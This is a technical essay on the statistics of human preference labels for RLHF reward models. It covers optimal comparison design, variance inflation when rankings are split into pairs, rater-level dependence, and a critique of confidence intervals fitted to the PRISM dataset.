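Pessimism is a way to handle wide intervals after the data are collected. The information matrix can also help prevent wide intervals, because it depends on the features and the scores but not on the picks. A developer with a rough estimate of $w$ can therefore predict how much a comparison will narrow the intervals before paying for it.

The most common criterion, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances of the weights instead. Adding one comparison with feature difference $d$ multiplies the determinant by

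$$1+P(1-P)\,d^\top Vd.$$

The best next comparison is therefore one with a wide interval for the reward difference and an uncertain outcome. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this rule to the last layer of a reward model and describes the two criteria as exploring the feature space and avoiding trivial questions. They can conflict because responses with very different features often differ obviously in quality.

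In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) choose the whole list of pairs before any rater sees one. They ignore the factor $P(1-P)$, which is unknown at that stage, and use only the features. Their method relies on a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which implies that a D-optimal design also minimises the largest value of $d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$ among all candidate pairs, and that this minimum is $q$. The average of $d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$ over a design's own pairs can't be below $q$, so under the optimal design no candidate pair has a value above that average. Scheid and colleagues prove that the resulting loss on the worst prompt is as small as any method can guarantee, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Because the selection doesn't depend on any picks, the usual intervals remain valid, which isn't guaranteed for methods that use earlier picks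 to select the next comparison.

The D-optimal design is harder to compute for larger choice sets because there are so many candidate sets. For example, 100 responses can form 3.9 million sets of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that makes the computation manageable by examining only a random sample of these sets at each step.

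Recent experiments suggest that a design that is good for estimating $w$ can also be good for training a policy, though this isn't guaranteed. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) compares an information-based design with one that concentrates on the responses the reference policy is most likely to produce. The information-based design led to much better policies in simulations with known rewards, a very uneven reference policy and small reward differences. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) comes closest to the model of Zhu and colleagues, with a linear reward on fixed features from the language model Gemma 2. Its selection method was better than D-optimal design at finding the best of eight responses, as judged by two larger reward models. Its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller than its advantage over selective sampling, another method for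 choosing comparisons.

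## Best-of-four and ranked labels at OpenAI: several comparisons from one judgment

The variance formulas for the linear reward model assume independent judgments, and whether a dataset meets that assumption depends partly on how its developers record and count the labels. In 2019, OpenAI's raters picked the best of four responses, and each choice counted once in fitting the reward model. By 2022, raters were ranking up to nine responses, and OpenAI split each ranking into as many as 36 pairwise comparisons. Treating those comparisons as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow, by an amount that depends on the label format.

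### Picking the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two were to continue book excerpts in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and two were to summarise news articles or Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). The company Scale AI supplied the raters. To train the reward model, the researchers used the top-choice log-likelihood with its sign reversed as the loss. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign.)

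In the style tasks, raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 picks to the original model in 88% of cases for positive continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. Training on 20,000 picks gave no clear improvement. The summary models used up to 60,000 labels. For 5% of the queries, five raters each gave a label, and the label counts include these repeats, so 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different queries.

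The researchers left error bars off their plots of win rate against the amount of data because they had no estimate of what they considered the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs. A standard error calculated from the picks doesn't include that randomness.

### What agreement rates can test

To check the quality of the labels, two authors answered 100 of the queries that five raters had also answered.

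| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| An author and a hired rater | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two hired raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| Random picks | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between authors and hired raters, but the appendix gives them as the rates between two hired raters. The appendix is probably right, since it describes the sample and gives margins of error.

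The Plackett-Luce model is compatible with any agreement rate between 25% and 100%, so low agreement is not evidence against it. Two people who choose independently with the same probabilities agree with probability $\sum_i P_i^2$. This is 32% for the Nora screen, 38% for four scores spaced 0.7 apart, and 62% for a spacing of 1.44. Agreement rates don't test IIA either, because that requires showing the same responses in different choice sets.

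But they can be used to test whether everyone has the same choice probabilities. If so, the three rates for a task would differ only by sampling error, and they differ by more than that. One possible explanation is that the authors had the same preferences as the hired raters but chose more carefully. The authors would then pick the raters' favourite responses more often than the raters did, so an author and a rater would agree at least as often as two raters. This fits the sentiment results, where an author and a rater agreed 44% of the time and two raters agreed 38% of the time. It doesn't fit the TL;DR results, where the same rates were 38% and 46%, although the margins of error leave some doubt.

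For summaries, the hired raters therefore seem to have judged by different criteria than the authors did. Ziegler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the trained models, which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. They suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. More labels from these raters would have narrowed the intervals around scores that reward copying.

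### InstructGPT's rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors worked on the project. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked them to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise results, from 6 for four responses to 36 for nine. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, and therefore between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers removed ties.

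At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in up to $K-1$ pairs and could affect that many separate updates. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. Each response then needed only one pass through the network, and accuracy on held-out data improved considerably.

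This change fixed the training but did not make the pairs independent. The gradient for a prompt still sums pairwise results that all come from one person's reading of the same texts.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Most of the apparent improvement over the 2019 rates of 38% and 46% may come from the format. The 2019 rates were for choosing the best of four, whereas two random answers to a pairwise question agree half the time. If the scores on a screen are evenly spaced, the 2019 rates correspond to about 64% and 70% agreement on a random pair from the screen.

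The labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the researchers dropped tied pairs from the training data. Dropping ties can exaggerate score differences. For example, if raters declare a tie whenever their impressions of two responses differ by less than half a point, a true difference of 0.5 will look like 0.62 in the remaining pairs.

### Label formats in recent datasets

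Liu and colleagues treat pairwise comparison as the standard format in RLHF, and most open datasets use it. The datasets differ more in how many people judge each set of responses than in format.

*ResponseRank* (2025) studies how strongly raters prefer one response over the other. It uses MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs with four judgments each. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five judgments per pair from a much larger pool of raters. The Infinity-Chat data in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) include pairwise preferences and ratings of single responses, with 25 people rating each response.

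Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, still uses the best-of-four format. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected its 233,319 picks in five countries. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, also compares it with HH, an older dataset of pairwise judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Label | Judgments per screen | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Better of two | 1 | 115 |
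| MultiPref | Better of two, with strength | 4 | 227 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Better of two | 3 to 5 | Over 6,400 |
| Community Alignment | Best of four | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 3,603 |

The HH data don't identify who made each judgment, so nobody can use them to measure how much one rater's choices resemble each other. Combining several judgments into a majority label exaggerates the score difference between responses. If 60% of people prefer a response, a majority of three people will prefer it 65% of the time. A model fitted to majority labels would then estimate a score difference of 0.61 instead of 0.41.

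### Counting one judgment several times

An analyst can split a top choice into pairwise comparisons, just as they can split a ranking. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives the example of a choice from $\{a,b,c\}$. If $a$ wins, the split data contain "$a$ beats $b$" and "$a$ beats $c$", but no comparison between $b$ and $c$.

Splitting a judgment into pairwise comparisons makes the standard errors wrong, but it doesn't bias the scores if the Plackett-Luce model holds. Saha and Gopalan explain that this is due to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Among the judgments in which either $i$ or $j$ won, $i$ won with the same probability as if the two had been the only options shown.

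To see how large it is, suppose again that all scores are equal and the features of the responses are independent draws with covariance matrix $S$. Each pair has a win probability of ½, so it adds half the winner's features minus half the loser's to the gradient. It also adds $\tfrac14dd^\top$ to the curvature, where $d$ is the difference in features. This is $\tfrac12S$ on average, since $dd^\top$ has expectation $2S$.

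For a top choice among four, the winner appears in three pairs and each loser in one. The gradient is therefore

$$\tfrac32\,\phi_{\text{winner}}-\tfrac12\,\phi_{\text{loser 1}}-\tfrac12\,\phi_{\text{loser 2}}-\tfrac12\,\phi_{\text{loser 3}}.$$

Its variance $J$ is the sum of the squared coefficients times $S$, or $3S$. The curvature $H$ from three pairs is $1.5S$. If the pairs were independent, $J$ and $H$ would be equal. Instead $J$ is twice as large, because the winner's features enter all three pairs with the same sign. For $M$ responses,

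$$H=\frac{M-1}{2}S,\qquad J=\Big[\frac{(M-1)^2}{4}+\frac{M-1}{4}\Big]S=\frac{M(M-1)}{4}S,\qquad \frac JH=\frac M2.$$

The correct variance is $H^{-1}JH^{-1}$, the same form that Zhu and colleagues give for split rankings. It is $M/2$ times the naive variance $H^{-1}$. With four responses, the naive 95% interval extends only $1.96/\sqrt2=1.39$ true standard errors to each side, so its actual coverage is 83%.

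In a full ranking, the response in position $j$ beats $M-j$ others and loses to $j-1$. Its coefficient in the gradient is half the difference between these counts, $(M+1-2j)/2$. For four responses, the coefficients are 3/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −3/2, and their squares add up to 5. The six pairs give a curvature of $3S$, so the naive variance is too small by a factor of 5/3. For $M$ responses, the squares add up to $M(M^2-1)/12$, which gives the $J$ used earlier to compare split and full rankings. Dividing $J$ by the curvature, $\tfrac{M(M-1)}{4}S$, gives a factor of $(M+1)/3$.

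| Responses shown | Top choice: variance too small by | Coverage | Full ranking: variance too small by | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 89% | 1.33 | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 83% | 1.67 | 87% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 64% | 3.33 | 72% |

An example with one set of four responses confirms the factor of two for top choices. Suppose 400 raters each pick the best of the four, and each response gets 100 picks. The variance of the difference between two estimated scores is 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. If an analyst splits the picks into 1,200 pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model, the model's variance formula gives 0.01, half the correct value.

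Unequal scores change the factor slightly. For the Nora screen, with cheerfulness as the only feature, it is 1.91 instead of 2. Splitting the top choice also loses 4% of the information in this example, but loses none when the scores are equal.

Using fewer pairs avoids the problem. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits each ranking into pairs that share no items. Under the Plackett-Luce model these pairs are independent, so the ordinary standard errors are correct. But a ranking of four gives only two such pairs, with about half the information in the full ranking.

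### A variance that allows for dependence

The better solution is to keep all the pairs and estimate $J$ from the data. Let $u_l$ be the gradient from judgment $l$ at the fitted weights, summed over all the pairs from that judgment, and let $H$ now be the total curvature. The sandwich variance of $\hat w$ is

$$\hat V=H^{-1}\Big(\sum_l u_lu_l^\top\Big)H^{-1}.$$

Adding up the pairs before multiplying is essential because the product $u_lu_l^\top$ then contains the cross-terms between pairs from one judgment, which the naive formula leaves out. Han and Xu call the split fit a quasi-likelihood method because it multiplies the probabilities of the pairs as if they were independent.

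The sandwich variance also doesn't depend on the scale of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, and this division cancels in the sandwich formula. Treating the averaged loss as a log-likelihood and inverting its curvature would make the variance for rankings of four 3.6 times too large, and the intervals nearly twice as wide as necessary.

Summing by choice set is still not enough if one rater's judgments are related. Suppose a rater likes long answers more than most people do. Each of that rater's picks will then tend to push the weight on length in the same direction. To allow for this, one adds up the gradients of all judgments by each rater $g$ before multiplying:

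$$J_{\text{rater}}=\sum_g U_gU_g^\top,\qquad U_g=\sum_{l\text{ by rater }g}u_l.$$

Grouping by rater already accounts for the dependence within a choice set, because one rater made the whole judgment, and for the dependence between successive turns of one conversation.

Judgments of the same prompt can be related even if they come from different raters. If the reward model underrates one response, most people who see that response will deviate from the model's predictions in the same direction. With $J_{\text{prompt}}$ defined in the same way, the estimate that allows for both kinds of dependence is

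$$J=J_{\text{rater}}+J_{\text{prompt}}-J_{\text{rater and prompt}}.$$

The last term groups judgments that share both the rater and the prompt. The first two terms both include these judgments, so the formula subtracts them once. If each prompt has only one rater, as for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, and no prompt recurs, then $J_{\text{prompt}}$ equals $J_{\text{rater and prompt}}$ and grouping by rater is enough.

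### Effective sample size

A simple formula shows how much the dependence matters. Suppose each of a rater's $m$ judgments contributes a gradient with variance $\sigma^2$ for the weight of interest, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum is

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced. Dividing the number of judgments by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

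InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts come to about 830 per contractor if all 40 did an equal share. If rankings by the same contractor have a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 829 × 0.01 = 9.3, and the effective sample size is about 3,570 rankings. The standard errors are then three times as large as those from grouping by choice set alone, and a nominal 95% interval that ignores the raters has 48% coverage.

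More labels from the same people would hardly help, because the effective sample size approaches the number of raters divided by $\rho$, or 4,000 in this example, as the number of judgments per rater grows. With the same correlation and equal workloads, Community Alignment's 233,319 picks would be equivalent to about 142,000 independent ones. Community Alignment has seven times as many judgments as InstructGPT but about 40 times the effective sample size, because 3,603 people made them.

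The correlation of 0.01 is an assumption, and the real value differs between features. It may be close to zero for spelling mistakes, which almost everyone dislikes, and much higher for length or tone. An experiment by Ouyang and colleagues suggests that raters' tastes differ somewhat. They divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences in the training groups but only 69.6% in the group left out.

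In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared the same 20 pairs of short stories, one by GPT-5 and one by GPT-4o, and preferred GPT-5's story in 60% of the 140 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from 52% to 68% and exclude an even split. The paper instead uses a model with separate effects for raters and story pairs, which gives an interval of 43.4% to 77.5%. This interval is about twice as wide, so the 140 judgments carried only about as much information as 32 independent ones.

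Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that a study needs about 730 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting a 56% preference. If each rater makes 50 judgments, and judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, which raises the number needed to about 2,500.

As with the Jester users, the interval should account for differences between raters only if the estimand is the preference of a wider population. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to a specific group of people, and estimating that group's preferences does not require grouping by rater. But a developer who releases a model to the public usually wants to know what the wider population prefers.

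### When there are too few raters

The precision of the sandwich variance estimate depends on the number of groups, not the number of judgments. With seven raters, $J_{\text{rater}}$ is a sum of only seven terms. It is also too small on average, because it uses weights fitted to the same raters' choices.

In the simplest case, raters all do the same amount of work, their tastes are normally distributed, and we estimate a single average. The interval of plus or minus 1.96 sandwich standard errors around the estimate then covers the true average 88% of the time with 7 raters, 92% with 15 and 94% with 40. Multiplying the variance by $R/(R-1)$ for $R$ raters and using the $t$ distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom restores 95% coverage. With 7 raters, the $t$ distribution raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.45.

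These figures are a best case, because the effective number of groups is smaller if a few raters make most of the judgments or if only a few see responses that differ in the relevant feature. For a single average, about 40 raters with similar workloads are probably enough. With fewer than about 15, even the corrected interval depends heavily on the assumption about their tastes.

A reward model with thousands of weights needs far more raters. The raters' gradients sum to zero at the MLE, so 40 raters span at most 39 independent directions. With 4,096 features, the estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 4,057 directions, however uncertain the weights really are. Grouping by rater can still give a usable interval for one reward difference chosen in advance, if the model is too small to fit each rater's peculiarities, but it cannot give the confidence ellipsoid that a pessimistic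 policy needs.

Different raters' choices may also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the design effect to groups of raters who work for the same vendor, in the same region or under similar conditions. InstructGPT's contractors came through Upwork and Scale AI, and two vendors are too few to estimate how much vendors vary. The 2026 paper also distinguishes the precision lost to correlation from bias. If a fraction $f$ of raters works under conditions that shift their choice probabilities by $\delta$, the average shifts by $f\delta$ whatever the correlation between raters. Widening the interval accounts for the lost precision but leaves the interval centred on the shifted value.

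## Reward intervals from 1,500 raters: the PRISM study

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, include differences between raters in the choice model, whereas grouping judgments by rater only widens the intervals to allow for them. In their model, a rater's age, education and other traits determine how closely the rater's choices follow a shared reward function. They derive confidence intervals for the reward and fit the model to PRISM, a public dataset that links each judgment to a profile of the rater.

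Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants filled in a survey and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own opening prompts, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The models had instructions to stay within 50 words. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their own values and two about something controversial, so disagreement should be more common than in most RLHF data. Some people held fewer than six conversations.

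### A shared reward and a personal scale

Let $t$ be a list of the rater's traits, $w$ the reward weights and $d=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$ the feature difference between two responses, as before. The model is

$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(t)\,w^\top d}},\qquad s(t)=t_0+\gamma^\top t.$$

The scale $s(t)$ multiplies every reward difference. If one response is better by one point, a rater with scale 1 picks it 73% of the time and a rater with scale 2 picks it 88%. A rater with scale 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the worse response. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues developed the idea for consumer choice in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010).

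Liu, Lu and Sun fix the coefficient of one rater feature, $t_0$, at 1. Without this constraint, doubling $w$ and halving $\gamma$ would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no data could determine either.

The log-likelihood is concave in $w$ for a given $\gamma$ and in $\gamma$ for a given $w$, but not in both together, so a search can stall away from the maximum. Liu, Lu and Sun alternate between the two:

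1. Keep the scales fixed and move $w$ a small step in the direction $\sum(\text{pick}-P)\,s(t)\,d$, where the pick is 1 if $y$ won and 0 otherwise.
2. Keep the new $w$ fixed and move $\gamma$ a small step in the direction $\sum(\text{pick}-P)\,(w^\top d)\,t$.
3. Repeat $T$ times.

(The algorithm as printed omits $t_0$ from the scale, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.)

The paper's theorem bounds the squared error by a term that shrinks geometrically with $T$ plus a term of order $1/n$, provided the search starts close enough to the truth. The theorem also assumes that the two blocks of parameters interact only weakly. PRISM can't satisfy that assumption, because larger weights and larger scales have much the same effect on choices, so the blocks always interact. If the scales are positive and roughly equal, and traits are unrelated to the responses, the inequality in the paper's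 Assumption 4 fails for any yes-or-no trait, such as gender, that more than one rater in 36 has. The algorithm may still converge on PRISM, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The cost of estimating the scale

If the algorithm converges, its estimates have the same limiting distribution as the MLE. Split the Fisher information per comparison into blocks for $w$ and $\gamma$. The information about $w$ that remains after estimating $\gamma$ is

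$$\tilde I = I_{ww}-I_{w\gamma}I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}I_{\gamma w},$$

and the estimated reward of a response with features $\phi$ satisfies

$$\sqrt n\,(\phi^\top\hat w-\phi^\top w)\;\to\;N\big(0,\;\phi^\top\tilde I^{-1}\phi\big).$$

The subtraction in $\tilde I$ makes the variance larger than it would be with known scales. Liu, Lu and Sun say that this accounts for heterogeneity, but they don't calculate how much it adds. There is a simple answer when reward differences are small and traits are unrelated to the responses. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $dd^\top$ over the comparisons, $m_2$ the mean squared scale, and $c$ the share of $m_2$ that a regression of the scale on the traits in $t$, without $t_0$, can reproduce. The variance of an estimated reward difference is then

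$$\frac{4}{n\,m_2}\left[d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d+\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{(w^\top d)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right].$$

The second term is the variance added by estimating the scales. It is zero for two equally good responses, because a difference of zero stays zero whatever the scale. With a single reward feature and two equal groups of raters, one with a known scale of 1 and the other with an unknown scale close to 1, $c$ is ½ and the variance doubles. With many features, the increase is small. Averaged over the training pairs, the first term is $q$, the number of features, and the second is $c/(1-c)$. For 2,048 features and $c=0.9$, estimating the scales adds about 0.4% to the variance.

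Liu, Lu and Sun checked the intervals in 2,000 simulations per sample size, with three reward features and two unknown trait coefficients.

| Pairs | Coverage, parameters | Mean length, parameters | Coverage, rewards of four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.958 | 2.55 | 0.917 to 0.943 |
| 400 | 0.948 | 1.64 | 0.922 to 0.923 |
| 600 | 0.952 | 1.26 | 0.949 to 0.953 |

With 2,000 repetitions, the sampling error of a coverage rate is about half a percentage point, so the shortfall at 400 pairs is real. At 600 pairs, coverage is right, but the average interval extends 0.63 to each side, more than any of the true parameters. The simulations test only the interval for one response's reward, not the interval for a difference between rewards, which uses another formula.

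### What the fit to PRISM found

Liu, Lu and Sun kept only the opening turn of each conversation and turned the scores into pairwise preferences, which gave 42,306 pairs. A score of 80 against 79 therefore counts as much as 95 against 10. The 2,048 reward features come from OPT-1.3B, a pretrained language model, with its last layer removed. Age, gender, education, employment, religion, location and other survey answers provide 38 rater features. The researchers trained on 80% of the pairs and used the rest to choose the training settings. They report these trait coefficients, among others:

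| Trait | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Age 45–54 | 0.252 | 0.247 to 0.257 |
| Age 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with LLMs | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Located in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Never married | 0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Employed full-time | 0.024 | 0.019 to 0.030 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
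| Religion: other | −0.035 | −0.048 to −0.023 |
| Education: other | −0.050 | −0.060 to −0.041 |
| Unsure whether they have used LLMs directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

If the scale of the baseline group is 1, a rater aged 55 to 64 with otherwise baseline traits has a scale of 1.283. When two responses differ in reward by one point, this higher scale raises the chance of picking the better one from 73% to 78%.

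The reported intervals are too narrow to be right. Each judgment by a man adds $P(1-P)(w^\top d)^2$ to the information about the coefficient for men. In terms of the log-odds $v=s\,w^\top d$, this is $P(1-P)v^2/s^2$, and $P(1-P)v^2$ is never above 0.44. So even if men had made all 42,306 judgments, with scale $s=1$ the interval would extend at least 0.014 to each side, but the reported one extends only 0.0035. If men made half the judgments, the minimum is 0.020. By the same calculation, the interval for fluent English would include zero.

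The reported widths would be possible with scales below about 0.25, but the coefficients for age 45–54 and for familiarity with LLMs already add up to 0.46.

These intervals should also be wider because a rater's traits are the same in every judgment, so a trait coefficient compares groups of people. If individual scales have a standard deviation of 0.3 around the values that raters' traits predict, that variation alone gives an interval of ±0.03 for the difference between 750 men and 750 women, however many judgments each person makes.

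### The variance of a reward difference

Liu, Lu and Sun compared two language models, zephyr-7b-beta and dolly-v2-7b, on their answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of test instructions. They counted a win only if the 95% interval for the reward difference excluded zero.

One prompt asked for a film review. The rewards were 0.494 for Zephyr and 0.472 for Dolly, and the interval for the difference, −1.138 to 1.183, includes zero, so the result was a tie. In Dolly's review of *Alita: Battle Angel*, Will Smith plays "James Cameron", who is actually the film's producer. Another prompt asked for a Bloody Mary recipe. Zephyr's answer scored 1.445 and Dolly's −0.101, with an interval of 0.384 to 2.708 for the difference, so Zephyr won, although its recipe used tequila instead of vodka. Across all 805 comparisons, Zephyr had six more wins than losses, for a win rate of 50.373% with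 ties counted as half.

The formula behind these intervals adds the variances of the two rewards. Liu, Lu and Sun justify this by saying that the answers come from different language models and are therefore independent. But the answers are fixed text by the time anyone scores them. The uncertainty is in $\hat w$, and both rewards use the same $\hat w$. With $V$ for the covariance matrix of $\hat w$, and $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ for the features of the two answers, the correct variance is

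$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_0^\top\hat w-\phi_1^\top\hat w)=\phi_0^\top V\phi_0+\phi_1^\top V\phi_1-2\,\phi_0^\top V\phi_1=d^\top Vd.$$

The published formula lacks the last term of the middle expression. For example, if a single feature has values 3 and 1 and its weight has a standard error of 0.1, the rewards differ by twice the weight, so the standard error of the difference is 0.2. The published formula gives $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}=0.32$. If the feature values are 1 and −1, the correct value is still 0.2, but the formula gives 0.14. The interval is therefore too wide when the errors in the two rewards are positively correlated and too narrow when they are negatively correlated.

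For answers to the same prompt, the correlation is almost certainly positive, because both feature vectors describe that prompt and have much in common. The shared part cancels in $d$, so the comparisons barely measure it, and it can dominate the variance of each single reward. The two examples fit this explanation, since both intervals extend 1.16 to each side despite different prompts and very different answers. If the correlation is 0.9, the correct interval extends only 0.37 to each side. The film reviews would still tie unless the correlation were above 0.9996, but other ties among the 805 comparisons could become wins or losses.

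Adding the same vector to the features of all responses also changes the published interval, although it changes neither the choices nor the reward differences. An analyst could therefore make the interval as wide as they liked. For dependent answers, Liu, Lu and Sun offer an upper bound that adds the two standard errors before squaring. The resulting interval is never too narrow, but in the usual case it is even wider than the published one, although $d^\top Vd$ is exact and no harder to compute.

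### Too many features and too few independent pairs

Correcting the formula would narrow the intervals, but the corrected intervals would probably be too narrow, partly because the 42,306 pairs come from about 8,000 screens, or 5.3 pairs per screen. A rater who scores four responses has in effect ranked them, and by the earlier calculation, treating the six pairs as independent lowers coverage to 87%. Differences between raters matter less here than they did for InstructGPT, because each person judged only about five screens. If judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, coverage falls from 87% to 83%. Grouping by rater would account for dependence both within screens and between screens judged by the same person.

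The number of features is a harder problem, because the theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while the number of pairs grows without limit. PRISM has about 33,800 training pairs for 2,086 parameters, or 16 per parameter. In the simulations, reward coverage was still only 92% with 80 pairs per parameter. The simulations had just five parameters, so the comparison is rough, but the theory doesn't guarantee accurate coverage with 16 pairs per parameter.

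Taken at face value, the theory predicts wide intervals. The earlier bound of $4q/n$ implies that the variance of a reward difference, averaged over the training pairs and measured on the rater's own scale, is at least 0.24. This corresponds to a standard error of 0.49.

The formula also requires training to have reached the maximum of the likelihood. Liu, Lu and Sun trained for 20 passes in batches of 32, about 21,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00005. Under plain gradient descent, that many steps would leave 90% of the starting error in a direction where the log-likelihood per pair has a curvature of 0.1. Choosing the number of passes by performance on held-out pairs can be sensible for prediction, because stopping early limits overfitting, but it makes the result a regularised estimate, with a bias and a variance that the formula doesn't describe.

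The reward model was also trained on PRISM responses that were meant to stay within 50 words, but tested on answers about films and cocktails that run to well over 100. The intervals rely on the reward staying linear in the features for these longer answers.

### Rationality or different values?

Liu, Lu and Sun call the scale "rationality" and take a low value as a sign of less reliable judgment. This is reasonable for some PRISM prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a participant who asked who South Africa's president was. One model named Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa, and a rater who prefers the outdated answer is probably less well informed. But PRISM also contains a cluster of prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious participants asking whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. It makes little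 sense to say that either the religious or the irreligious participants follow the true reward more rationally.

The model can represent a difference in values only as a difference in scale. Suppose most raters want cheerful responses and a minority wants short ones, with length unrelated to cheerfulness. The shared reward will mostly measure cheerfulness. The minority's choices are unrelated to cheerfulness, so their best-fitting scale is close to zero, the same as for people who click at random. These raters could therefore get the lowest rationality score even if their choices were perfectly consistent.

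Economists have argued over this problem for years. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, warned that attempts to separate scale heterogeneity from coefficient heterogeneity were misguided. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, define scale heterogeneity as all of a person's weights being larger or smaller together, and conclude that it "is not identified separately from other sources of heterogeneity". Liu, Lu and Sun cite work by Davis, Burton and Kragt as empirical support for their model, but those three researchers repeat Hess and Rose's warning in a working paper.

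That debate is mainly about random differences between people, but PRISM records raters' traits, which makes part of the question testable. The scale model implies that the weights of two groups are proportional, so if older raters' weight on accuracy is 28% larger, their weights on length and tone must also be 28% larger. An analyst could fit separate weights for each group on a few interpretable features and test whether the ratio between the groups is the same for every feature. Even exactly proportional weights wouldn't show that one group is more rational, because choices depend only on the size of the weights relative to the noise. A group that cares more about everything therefore looks the same as a group that makes fewer mistakes.

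In a related result on apparent noise, *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) finds that differences between individuals account well for why some pairs of options seem harder to compare than their difference in value can explain.

Differences in the topics raters chose could also produce the coefficients. Participants wrote their own prompts, so their traits are not independent of the responses they rated in PRISM, contrary to what Liu, Lu and Sun suggest when they interpret their assumptions. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that older people asked more about elections and travel. If the models' answers about travel differ more clearly in quality than their answers on other topics, and the reward features capture only part of that difference, older raters will seem more rational than they are.

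### Choosing the best of N answers cautiously

In best-of-$N$ selection, a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one. Liu, Lu and Sun propose picking the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward instead of the highest estimated reward, which applies Zhu and colleagues' idea of pessimism to a list of candidates. They generated 128 answers to each AlpacaFarm prompt and scored the selected ones with Eurus-RM-7B, a separate reward model standing in for human judgment. They also added pessimism to three existing methods, which penalise answers that are unusual (by Wasserstein or KL distance) or short.

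| $N$ | Best-of-$N$ | Pessimistic | Gain | Gain, Wasserstein | Gain, KL | Gain, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 1.7 | −1.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 5.7 | 12.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 | −1.1 | 0.8 |

Pessimism helps in 17 of 20 cases, by at most 3.3%. The table has no standard errors, and the 20 cases are not independent tests because they share the same prompts and the same learned reward.

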